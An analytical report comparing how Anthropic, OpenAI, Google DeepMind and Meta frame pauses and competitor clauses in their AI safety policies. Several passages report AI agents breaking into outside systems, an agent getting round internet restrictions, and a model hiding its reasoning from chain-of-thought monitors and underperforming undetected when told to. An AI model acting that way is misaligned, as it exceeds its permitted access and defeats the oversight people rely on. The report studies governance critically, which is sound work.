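Version 2.0, from October 2024, added a step before the pause. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not supply immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures. These had to give the same level of assurance as the full standard but could be faster or simpler to introduce. For example, Anthropic could block every answer on a dangerous subject while engineers finished a more precise filter. If interim measures were not enough,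 Anthropic would withdraw the model from use. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

This loosened the wording of the rule only slightly, because the interim measures had to work as well as the ones they stood in for. But it let two executives decide whether the measures met that standard, at the point when a pause would have been most expensive.

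Version 3.0 contains no general promise to pause. Suppose Anthropic was training a model that had reached a threshold for biological weapons, and the safeguards for that threshold included protection against theft by a foreign government, but Anthropic's security could only stop criminals.

| Version | What Anthropic would have to do |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause until the protection was ready |
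| 2.0, October 2024 | Find a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, or pause |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep at least its ASL-3 protections and discuss the gap in a public report, but it could continue training |

Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, called the move away from "implied unilateral commitments" to pause its biggest change. They add that people disagree about how strong the commitment ever was. "Implied" seems too weak for version 1.0, in which Anthropic explicitly committed to pausing. It fits the later description of the policy better, because there Anthropic promised not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate measures, which implies that it would pause if it lacked them.

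Anthropic's public history of its policy lists no pause under versions 1 and 2. In May 2025, when Anthropic could no longer rule out that a model needed ASL-3 safeguards, it introduced them in time for the launch, after narrowing the standard's requirements for protection against insiders. A company that promises to pause until it meets a safety standard can always weaken the standard instead, because it also writes the standard.

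### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which announced the rewritten policy, assesses what the earlier versions achieved. Anthropic had hoped that strict requirements would push its own staff to develop safeguards, that other companies would copy the policy, and that thresholds would help governments and companies agree on when to act. It had also expected governments to be helping to provide the most demanding safeguards by the time its models needed them.

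Anthropic thinks the first two hopes largely came true. Staff built better filters for dangerous biology because the ASL-3 standard required them, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. The other two did not. Anthropic found that its models could approach a threshold without anyone being able to tell whether they had crossed it. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too limited to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended. Anthropic took precautions in such cases, but its uncertainty made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Political priorities had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

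Anthropic's remaining reason was that it might not be able to meet the higher requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes five levels of security for model weights. RAND considers the highest level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined its own higher levels so loosely that they would be easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose.

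Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, so staff would be under pressure to interpret doubtful results favourably. They might judge results more honestly under a rule with milder consequences. This is a good argument for the change, but it also gives reason to doubt the company's earlier judgements.

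RAND's evidence concerns the fifth security level, so it supports only part of what Anthropic did. Version 3.0 also moved the fourth level, which is meant to protect weights from state-level attackers, from Anthropic's commitments to its recommendations for the industry. A fourth-level system may be too slow or expensive for one company to build while its rivals go without, but that doesn't make it impossible.

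In Anthropic's account of its success, staff built the ASL-3 filters because the company could not launch certain models without them. This is also a difficulty for the new policy, version 3.0, which removes that pressure for stronger safeguards in the future and relies on published goals instead.

### How version 3.0 works

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of other developers from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some stronger steps depend on other developers, including on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over them.

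| Part of the policy | What it contains | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own commitments | At least ASL-3 protections at the thresholds for chemical and biological weapons; an account of model capabilities and monitoring at the sabotage threshold | Binding on Anthropic whatever its rivals do |
| Recommendations for the industry | A "strong argument" at certain thresholds that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely; protection of weights from state-level thieves | Anthropic will "strive to advance" them |
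| Frontier Safety Roadmap | Public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy | Not binding, but Anthropic grades its progress in public |
| Risk Reports | An assessment of the overall risk from Anthropic's models and its reasons for continuing | Required every three to six months |

The threshold for automated AI research shows how weak the new commitments can be. The old entry-level threshold required Anthropic to make a case that it had reduced the risks. Anthropic now commits only to pursuing the relevant goals in its Roadmap, as Williams and Freund explain, and it says those goals are not hard commitments.

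Some of those goals are ambitious. Anthropic wants to build an automated method of attacking its own systems that finds more flaws than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme combined. It also wants to keep central records of all its critical development work and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by staff or AI systems. Others were easier, such as launching "moonshot" research projects in security. On 2 April 2026, just over five weeks after publishing the policy, Anthropic reported that it had launched these projects, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones for them.

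Risk Reports are the more substantial replacement for the pause. They cover all of Anthropic's public models, and any internal-only models that it decides pose significant extra risk. Each report must explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards relate to each other. Anthropic could conclude that the industry as a whole poses an unacceptably high risk and still continue its own work. If it justifies continuing partly on the basis of marginal risk, meaning the risk its own work adds, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

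At first, Anthropic required independent review only when a report covered an extremely capable model and the company had removed a significant amount of text from the public version. In April, version 3.2 also allowed the Trust to request an outside review. An outside party also checks once a year whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, and employees can report possible violations anonymously.

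### What the change gained and lost

Williams and Freund at first reacted badly to version 3.0, mainly because it removed the commitment to pause, but became more positive as they studied it. Their main worry is that Anthropic has become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, a release without adequate safeguards would have visibly broken a promise and attracted criticism from the public and perhaps attention from regulators. A pause would have shown governments that a leading company thought the danger was serious enough to lose money over. A Risk Report that describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies the release is unlikely to get the same attention.

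They also note that some people have lost trust in Anthropic because the company had let them believe the pause was more binding than it was. Other developers may now weaken their own promises without publishing anything comparable to Risk Reports. Under the new system, Anthropic is still "grading its own homework", since it sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses what to redact.

Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards. It will now publish a structured explanation of why it is continuing development, including for some internal models. Williams and Freund say no other frontier developer does this. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it would break. On balance they support the change, if Anthropic carries it out well.

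Williams and Freund's judgement is reasonable, but they compare the new policy mainly with an old promise that they doubted Anthropic would keep. Anthropic could have made the promise smaller and easier to keep. Williams and Freund suggest a minimum level of staff or investment for the Roadmap's goals, or a requirement that the board approve the release of very capable models. Neither would cost much or depend on what other companies do.

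They also found it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet even its remaining commitments. Version 3.1 partly addressed this in April by stating that Anthropic remains free to pause development whenever it considers this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Anthropic said this had been true of version 3.0 as well. The clarification means the policy cannot be read as a promise to continue development. However, a company can pause without a policy that allows it, and the new sentence does not specify any circumstance in which Anthropic must.

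### OpenAI's Critical rule

OpenAI's rule sounds more demanding. Under the 2025 version of its framework, if a model reaches the Critical level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

The halt applies only until safeguards are "specified", so OpenAI can end it by deciding what protection a Critical model needs. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk during development, so OpenAI must follow the standard it sets. Once that standard exists, the framework treats a Critical model much like a High one, except that the safeguards must be in place earlier.

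Under the Beta framework of 2023, OpenAI could continue developing a model only if its score with safeguards was High or below. It therefore had to show that safeguards had lowered a model's score from Critical, while under version 2 it has to judge that they are sufficient. OpenAI changed its rule for release in the same way, replacing a fixed threshold with a judgment.

OpenAI had not yet defined a Critical standard when it wrote version 2 of its framework. That version describes only a High standard, with examples of suitable safeguards and controls.

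### What OpenAI did when Astra approached the threshold

OpenAI was already restricting its research when it began to suspect that Astra was Critical. During a test in July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July breach | Stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume |
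| After the July breach | Paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that it would change its framework |
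| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Placed Astra at Critical in cybersecurity and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that these pauses caused long delays to research while engineers rebuilt training environments. OpenAI isolated risky work from the internet so that a break-in at one point would not by itself give access to it, and removed shared services that a model might exploit.

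The company also began monitoring much more of its research. Detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who have another 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

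This kind of pause is more practical than the one in either company's framework. It applies to a single piece of work, it has a deadline, and staff have to stop when they are uncertain. But it would not help with a danger that builds up slowly across many models, or one that the detectors miss.

### Whether OpenAI specified a Critical standard first

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards before it released Astra. The framework requires OpenAI to specify a Critical standard before continuing development, and it is less clear that OpenAI did this.

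OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the announcement of 7 August, lists isolated test environments, limits on network access, encryption of the model's weights and monitoring of all its work as an agent. The August post on pacing describes these controls in more detail. In its post of 1 September, OpenAI says the safeguards must cover both attackers using the model and the model taking harmful action on its own. None of the three posts cites a Critical standard or mentions the rule about halting development.

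OpenAI may have defined the standard internally. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes a longer Safeguards Report, which the company keeps private partly because attackers could use some of the details. The Safety Advisory Group relied on the full report for its recommendation on the release, as did OpenAI's leadership in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient. The requirements in the public posts also arguably amount to a standard, whatever OpenAI calls them.

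Even on that generous reading, OpenAI did not fully stop development while it worked out the requirements. On 18 August, some training and testing of Astra was continuing under the stricter controls, while a significant number of other tasks were still waiting. OpenAI could reply that the duty to halt begins when a model reaches Critical, and that in August it knew only that Astra might have reached that level. Its framework requires extra safeguards for models it expects to become Critical, but does not explicitly require a halt.

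If that is OpenAI's reading, the rule may never force it to stop. OpenAI decides when to classify a model, so it can keep working under precautions while the classification is uncertain, write the standard in the meantime, and announce the classification and the standard together once the safeguards are ready. It did much the same with Astra, announcing on the same day that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. The precautions were sensible, and they probably did more for safety than a strict halt that lasted only until the standard was written. But they do not show that OpenAI would stop developing a model it wanted to continue developing.

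### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI could have tried to keep Astra at High. A model reaches Critical if it can either build working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

In the company's own tests, experts gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser in 29 hours, but the experts later found that the copy it attacked lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account within 12 hours.

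Irregular, an outside security company, also tested Astra and found a large improvement, but did not get the same result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. Some of its attacks exploited previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

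OpenAI applied the Critical label even though it could have argued that a browser and an operating system are not "many" systems, and pointed to Irregular's results. This counts in its favour, and shows that a threshold can work even when the evidence is mixed. It also weakens the suspicion that a company will never admit a model has crossed a threshold if the consequence is severe, although the consequence here was milder than the framework's wording suggests.

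### What OpenAI restricted at release

OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity features, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for vetted defenders.

When testers asked Astra to write attacks demonstrating software flaws, it completed 2.4 percent of the tasks without Daybreak Blue and 92 percent with it. Much of the protection therefore depends on OpenAI giving access to the right people and on those people keeping their accounts secure. Members must use stronger account security, and OpenAI plans for the danger of stolen or misused accounts.

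The ordinary version also resists manipulation better than its predecessor. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing companies found no way around the full set of safeguards that was serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria, although OpenAI's own searches had found some that it then had to fix.

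To test whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra would misbehave on their own, OpenAI gave them very hard or impossible hacking tasks and left tempting security systems that they could reach. Sol tried to get into those systems in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that Astra is reliable in other settings.

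The warning matters because the second layer of protection has become weaker in one respect. OpenAI monitors Astra partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to perform badly on purpose, it could do so without detection, and it sometimes evaded the monitors while carrying out sabotage that testers had requested. OpenAI has mostly seen this when it instructed the model to hide, so it is not evidence that Astra hides by choice. But monitors are meant to catch a model whose training has failed, and such a model might try to hide.

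OpenAI called the remaining risk sufficiently small, which is the same test it applies to High models. Its framework sets no stricter test for releasing a Critical model.

### Critical models in other fields

The rule is likely to come up again in biology. OpenAI has started preparing for a model that could help an expert create a new pathogen, and it brought together 25 scientific and biosecurity leaders for two days to discuss the danger. The system card describes a growing list of safeguards that OpenAI is considering for such a model, so the company does not seem to have settled on a Critical standard for biology.

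Astra scored below the warning mark on all four tests OpenAI now uses for its biology threshold. It came closest on predicting which altered versions of a harmless virus shell will assemble correctly, scoring 0.528 against a mark of 0.6. This was no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 0.529. If a later model crossed the threshold before OpenAI had chosen its safeguards, the company would have to halt development or explain why the rule did not apply.

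In AI self-improvement, Astra had not even reached the High threshold on OpenAI's test of finding errors in research experiments. Outside its framework, OpenAI wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening now and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

The framework leaves the decision about whether to proceed to the company. The statement goes further in one way, because OpenAI says the decision must also depend on informed democratic choices. But OpenAI does not say there who would make those choices or how it would know they had been made, and "should not" is weaker than a commitment to halt.

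### The rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI said in its August post on pacing that it needed a broader approach than its current framework. It plans to combine monitoring, alignment and security in the new version and apply them throughout training as well as at release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Jakob Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, describing "an incredible feeling of urgency" about preparing for similar developments outside OpenAI.

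OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework by early October 2026. When it classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked the words "Preparedness Framework" to its post about the 2025 update. The system card published two days later uses the same definition of Critical in cybersecurity as the 2025 text. OpenAI therefore classified and released its first Critical model under rules it had already said were too narrow.

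In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework, separate from its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices meet legal requirements in California and Europe. The company said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI has announced the rewrite's direction but not its rules. Adding requirements for each stage of training would tighten the framework, because version 2 concentrates on the period just before release, except for Critical models and some internal uses of High ones. It is unclear whether OpenAI will define a Critical standard that outsiders can read or replace the halt rule with the case-by-case restrictions it used in August. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, links the decision to both the breach and Astra nearing the threshold, so OpenAI will be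 writing the rule with a particular model and product in mind.

It is also unclear who will apply the new rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### Which pauses the rules required

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work again later in the summer or autumn. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests.

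In late September OpenAI paused training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable models after one of its agents bypassed restrictions on internet access during a training run, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

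| Pause in 2026 | Immediate reason | Did a framework rule require it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's limits on code and internet tools, July | The Hugging Face breach | No, OpenAI chose it |
| OpenAI's two-week training pause | The Hugging Face breach | No, OpenAI chose it |
| OpenAI's pause of Astra work without strict controls, August | Astra might be Critical | Largely, because Critical models need safeguards during development |
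| OpenAI's hold on its largest training run, until 28 August | The breach and Astra's abilities | Partly, since the run was for future versions of Astra |
| Anthropic's halted evaluations and training environments | Followed break-ins during its tests | No general pause rule existed |
| OpenAI's pause of work with tools, September | An agent got round internet restrictions | Apparently chosen after the incident |
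| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal tests | No rule cited in the reported reason |

The framework was somewhat relevant to the pauses OpenAI chose. It requires the company to review its safeguards if it finds evidence that they aren't working, and a break-in by its own agents is strong evidence of that. But OpenAI could have carried out that review without pausing training.

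Most of these pauses were therefore responses to incidents. The frameworks had tied a halt to what a model can do, such as finding unknown flaws in software, but OpenAI's agents did serious damage in July even though the company had not rated any of its models Critical. A rule that also required a pause after a serious escape or break-in would have fit the events of 2026 better. It would also be easier to apply, because a company can usually establish that a break-in happened, but may spend weeks deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

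Anthropic paused some of its work although no general rule required it to, and version 3.1 leaves it free to do so. The pause affected certain tests and training environments and lasted only weeks. The promise Anthropic gave up in February covered a much harder case, in which the missing safeguards might take years to build and competitors would keep developing their models.

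## Clauses that tie safeguards to what competitors do

Anthropic no longer promises to pause whenever its safeguards fall short, but it still promises to delay its most capable models while it is well ahead of its rivals. By contrast, OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival goes without them. Both are competitor clauses, because they make a developer's precautions depend on what other developers do.

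Competitor clauses take three forms. Some let a company weaken its safeguards after a rival builds or releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Others commit a company to safeguards at least as good as its rivals'. The third kind commits a company to pause, but only while it is ahead of its rivals.

A promise to "match competitors" is ambiguous. Suppose a company's safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempts to get help with a pathogen. If a rival stops 98, the company has to improve its safeguards to match. If the rival stops only 40, the company could match it by letting 50 more succeed.

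### When OpenAI may lower its safeguards

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's 2025 framework, headed "Marginal risk", applies if another frontier developer has a system at High or Critical in one of the fields OpenAI tracks, without safeguards comparable to those OpenAI has committed to. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that this has happened before it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that field. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to back up that claim.

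The trigger is wider than it looks in press coverage. Fortune (2025) quoted a line about a developer that "releases a high-risk system". The framework itself covers a rival that might "develop or release" one, so a model that a rival uses only internally could also count.

OpenAI would find some rivals much easier to check than others. If a rival published its model's weights, OpenAI could run its own biology tests on the model and see how easily the refusals could be removed. If the rival sold access through a website, OpenAI could test the refusals but would see little of the rival's monitoring. If the model were unreleased, OpenAI would have to rely on leaks or what the rival disclosed. OpenAI does not define "rigorously", and no outsider has to agree that it has met the standard.

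The permission covers only one field at a time, so a rival's poor safeguards in cybersecurity cannot justify weaker ones in biology. But biology and chemistry count as a single field. The two companies' models also do not have to be at the same capability level, so a rival's model at High could in principle justify weaker safeguards on an OpenAI model at Critical, although OpenAI would struggle to show that this left the overall risk about the same.

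### How the three conditions work together

Suppose 100 people want help with a pathogen, and each tries both a rival's model and OpenAI's. The rival's model gives usable help to 60 of them. The table shows how many would get help from at least one model, assuming that success with one doesn't change the chance of success with the other.

| OpenAI's safeguards | People OpenAI's model helps | People at least one model helps |
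|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2 | 61 |
| Weaker | 10 | 64 |
| Barely better than the rival's | 59 | 84 |

OpenAI's safeguards are more protective than the rival's in every row, so the requirement to stay ahead of the rival would allow all three. Ruling out the last row depends on the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI would have to decide whether going from 61 people to 64 is a "meaningful" increase. The Decoder summarised this condition as requiring that overall risk not rise, which is stricter than what OpenAI wrote.

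The answer also depends on how many of the people who get past OpenAI's safeguards would have got past the rival's anyway, which OpenAI could hardly measure. If all of them would have, the total stays at 60 even in the last row. A company that wanted to relax its safeguards would have an incentive to assume a large overlap.

The requirement that OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's is weakest when the rival has published its model's weights. Anyone can retrain such a model to stop refusing requests, so almost any safeguard OpenAI kept would be more protective. Such a rival's conduct would also be the easiest for OpenAI to confirm. If several rivals had dangerous models, OpenAI would only have to be more protective than the one it was responding to, even if other competitors were more careful.

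Public acknowledgement is the easiest condition for outsiders to check, but OpenAI sets no deadline for it and does not specify who would receive the information about its safeguards. The framework also lets OpenAI redact what it discloses about results and safeguards to protect safety or intellectual property, so outsiders might see little evidence.

### How rivals' models enter OpenAI's ordinary reviews

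Section 4.2 of the framework, which has attracted less discussion, also requires OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a set of safeguards is good enough. The group reviews the models already in use that have crossed OpenAI's thresholds, along with any public evidence of how their developers protect them.

Section 4.3 lets OpenAI lower the safeguards it requires, whereas section 4.2 can change whether the group thinks existing safeguards meet the requirement. Under section 4.2, if 60 of 100 people already get dangerous help from a rival's model, the group could conclude that safeguards that let 10 people get such help from OpenAI's model sufficiently minimize the risk. It would not have to rigorously confirm the rival's conduct, announce that a rival had influenced the decision, or show that OpenAI's safeguards were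 stronger.

OpenAI does not explain how sections 4.2 and 4.3 fit together. The better reading is that any reduction made because of a rival has to meet the conditions in section 4.3, since those conditions would otherwise be easy to avoid. But section 4.2 does not state this limit. The main protection is OpenAI's general promise to publish its reasons for major releases, including any other context about a model that was decisive. If the baseline was decisive, the public should learn of it, unless OpenAI redacted that part.

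OpenAI tells the group to consider the baseline but does not say whether a high baseline should favour weaker or stronger safeguards. If attackers could use a rival's model for one part of a project and OpenAI's for another, for example, the rival's release would be a reason for OpenAI to be more careful.

### Anthropic's exceptions in 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's first policy had a very narrow exception under which it might loosen its own restrictions. Williams and Freund quote its example of an "extreme emergency", in which "a clearly bad actor" is scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe is likely and imminent unless someone stops it. AI also had to be useful for the defence.

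Anthropic's 2023 exception allowed it to move faster because its AI might help to prevent the disaster, whereas OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards because they achieve less once a rival has gone without them. A competitor that merely had worse safeguards would have fallen far short of the situation Anthropic described.

In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic replaced the emergency condition with one that ordinary competition could meet. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was "on track to imminently pass", one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic said that in that case it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

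This change greatly loosened the clause. The other developer no longer had to be a bad actor or threaten an imminent catastrophe, and Anthropic could act on a forecast. OpenAI's later clause is stricter about forecasts, because OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's system exists. Williams and Freund conclude that the footnote made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, including the promise to pause.

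Few readers seem to have understood it that way. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes significant responsibility for the 2026 rewrite, says the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep to similar ones. The post also accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had committed to pausing alone, and that Anthropic is responsible for this. The footnote in version 2.0 supports the claim about the warning, but the emergency exception in version 1.0 supports it much less, because it concerned a far more extreme case than a rival with lower standards.

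### Anthropic's three commitments since 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic moved its competitor clauses from a footnote to an appendix and changed its starting point from strong safeguards to weaker requirements. Version 2.0 allowed the company to lower its safeguards if rivals did not have similar ones. It now adopts stronger requirements if rivals have them or if it has a clear lead.

The two arrangements give similar results when Anthropic knows what its rivals are doing, but not when it doesn't. If Anthropic couldn't tell whether a rival protected its weights against foreign governments, it had no grounds under the old policy for using the exception and had to keep the stronger safeguard. Under the new policy, the same uncertainty leaves it without grounds for applying the commitment, so it can go without that safeguard. Anthropic warns in the appendix that it often won't have enough information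 to know whether a commitment applies and will have to use its judgement, so such uncertainty is likely to be common.

The first commitment applies when Anthropic is in the lead, meaning that it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to develop one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. Anthropic will then delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

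Rivals catch up during a pause of this kind, which tends to bring it to an end. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead, needs a year to build the missing safeguards, and regards any lead of more than three months as significant. If it stops work and its rivals keep their pace, the duty to delay ends after six months, with the safeguards half finished. Anthropic does not specify how long a significant lead is. It also needs less evidence to end the pause than to begin it, since it must have clear evidence of a lead at the start but can resume once it no longer believes it has one.

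Another commitment applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then do at least as well as those competitors overall, and must delay its own highly capable models until it can. Because the condition covers "all" such competitors, one careless competitor would be enough to free Anthropic from any duty under this commitment to match the careful ones.

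The remaining commitment, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", applies if even one competitor has introduced a safeguard that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could introduce for similar or less effort or cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match or exceed it. The commitment is not limited to highly capable models, so it can apply to products already on sale. But it does not necessarily require a delay, and it does not cover a safeguard that was cheap for a rival but would be expensive for Anthropic. Williams and Freund consider the commitment a valuable addition and hope other companies will copy it.

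### What Anthropic must do when it leads, is level or trails

The two commitments that can delay a model depend on Anthropic's position in the race and on how careful its rivals are. The table covers cases where Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model.

| Anthropic's position | Every relevant rival is known to have strong safety measures | At least one does not, or Anthropic cannot tell |
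|---|---|---|
| Clearly ahead, with no rival close | No rival is close enough to count, so Anthropic must delay until it has a strong safety argument or loses its lead | Same |
| Level, or only slightly ahead | Match or exceed the rivals' overall protection, and delay if necessary | No delay required |
| Behind | Match or exceed the rivals' overall protection, and delay if necessary | No delay required |

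The appendix treats Anthropic the same whether it is level with its competitors or behind them. A small lead changes little, because a lead counts only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In a close race with one careless competitor, the situation Anthropic wrote version 3.0 to address, neither commitment would make Anthropic hold a model back.

Anthropic would still have to keep at least its ASL-3 protections for models that could help with chemical or biological weapons, whatever its rivals did. In version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover.

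Whether Anthropic's two commitments to delay apply depends as much on the meaning of "highly capable" as on the competitive position. Anthropic uses the term for a model past its threshold for automated AI research, so a model that was very dangerous in biology but below that threshold would not trigger either delay. Anthropic raised the threshold in July 2026, which made the commitments apply later even though their wording was almost unchanged. Its changelog explains the new threshold but does not mention this effect.

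Anthropic's recommendations for the industry base the protection of model weights on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not have to guard against theft by each other. If the most capable foreign laboratories joined such a regime, the recommended level of security could therefore fall because rivals were behaving well, rather than because they were careless.

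### When Anthropic relies on marginal risk

Since version 3.0 of its safety framework, Anthropic has not needed a special exception to continue while rivals take greater risks, because it can argue in a Risk Report that its own models add relatively little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

If Anthropic finds that the risk from the industry as a whole is high, and relies even partly on this argument, it has to cover four extra subjects in the report:

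- how its models' abilities and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- any benefits of keeping its models in use or developing better ones
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If the argument plays "a major role" in the decision to go ahead, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve it too. Anthropic itself would have to decide whether the argument had played a major role or only a supporting one, which would not require approval from the board or the Trust.

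This procedure gives the public more information than OpenAI's section 4.2, which requires no comparison with named rivals. It also requires Anthropic to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk. But Anthropic does not promise, as OpenAI does, to stay more protective than the rival in question. It could report that a competitor had better safeguards and continue anyway, as long as it explained why and kept its fixed commitments.

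### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind described the same problem when it announced version 2.0 of its framework. It called security a "collective-action problem" because one developer's protections do society much less good if others do not adopt them (Google DeepMind, 2025). If five companies have equally dangerous models and only one secures its weights, a thief can steal from the other four.

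The announcement concludes that developers should work towards common standards, but it does not specify what Google DeepMind would do if they failed to. The company has since raised its own standard. The April 2026 version of its framework requires stronger security for misuse risks, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. A developer can therefore strengthen its safeguards before others do, even while believing that they would work better if everyone had them.

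Meta's first framework, from 2025, let competitors matter at an earlier stage, when the company decided whether a model had reached a threshold. Part of the test was whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. On an ordinary reading, a model does not uniquely enable something that a rival's model also makes possible. A competitor's release could therefore keep a Meta model below the Critical threshold without Meta weakening any safeguard or announcing an exception.

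Meta's 2026 standard, which is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to the catastrophe, makes this much less likely because two models can both contribute substantially to the same attack. The change therefore tightened Meta's framework.

### The clauses compared

The table compares OpenAI's and Anthropic's provisions. The entries for Anthropic's first two versions follow Williams and Freund's account of them.

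| Provision | Trigger | Who judges | What may change | Disclosure | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 (2025) | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI | Required safeguards in that field may fall | Public acknowledgement, and information to support the comparison | More protective than that rival, with no meaningful rise in overall risk |
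| OpenAI, section 4.2 (2025) | Rivals' models in use have crossed OpenAI's thresholds | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | The group may find the same safeguards sufficient or insufficient | Only the general account of reasons for major releases | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Anthropic, version 1.0 (2023) | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | Anthropic | Restrictions may loosen | None described | None described |
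| Anthropic, version 2.0 (2024) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | Required safeguards may fall | A case for regulation, made to the US government | None described |
| Anthropic in the lead (since 2026) | Clear evidence that no rival will soon have a highly capable model | Anthropic | Development and release wait for a strong safety argument | No separate announcement required | ASL-3 protections at the chemical and biological thresholds |
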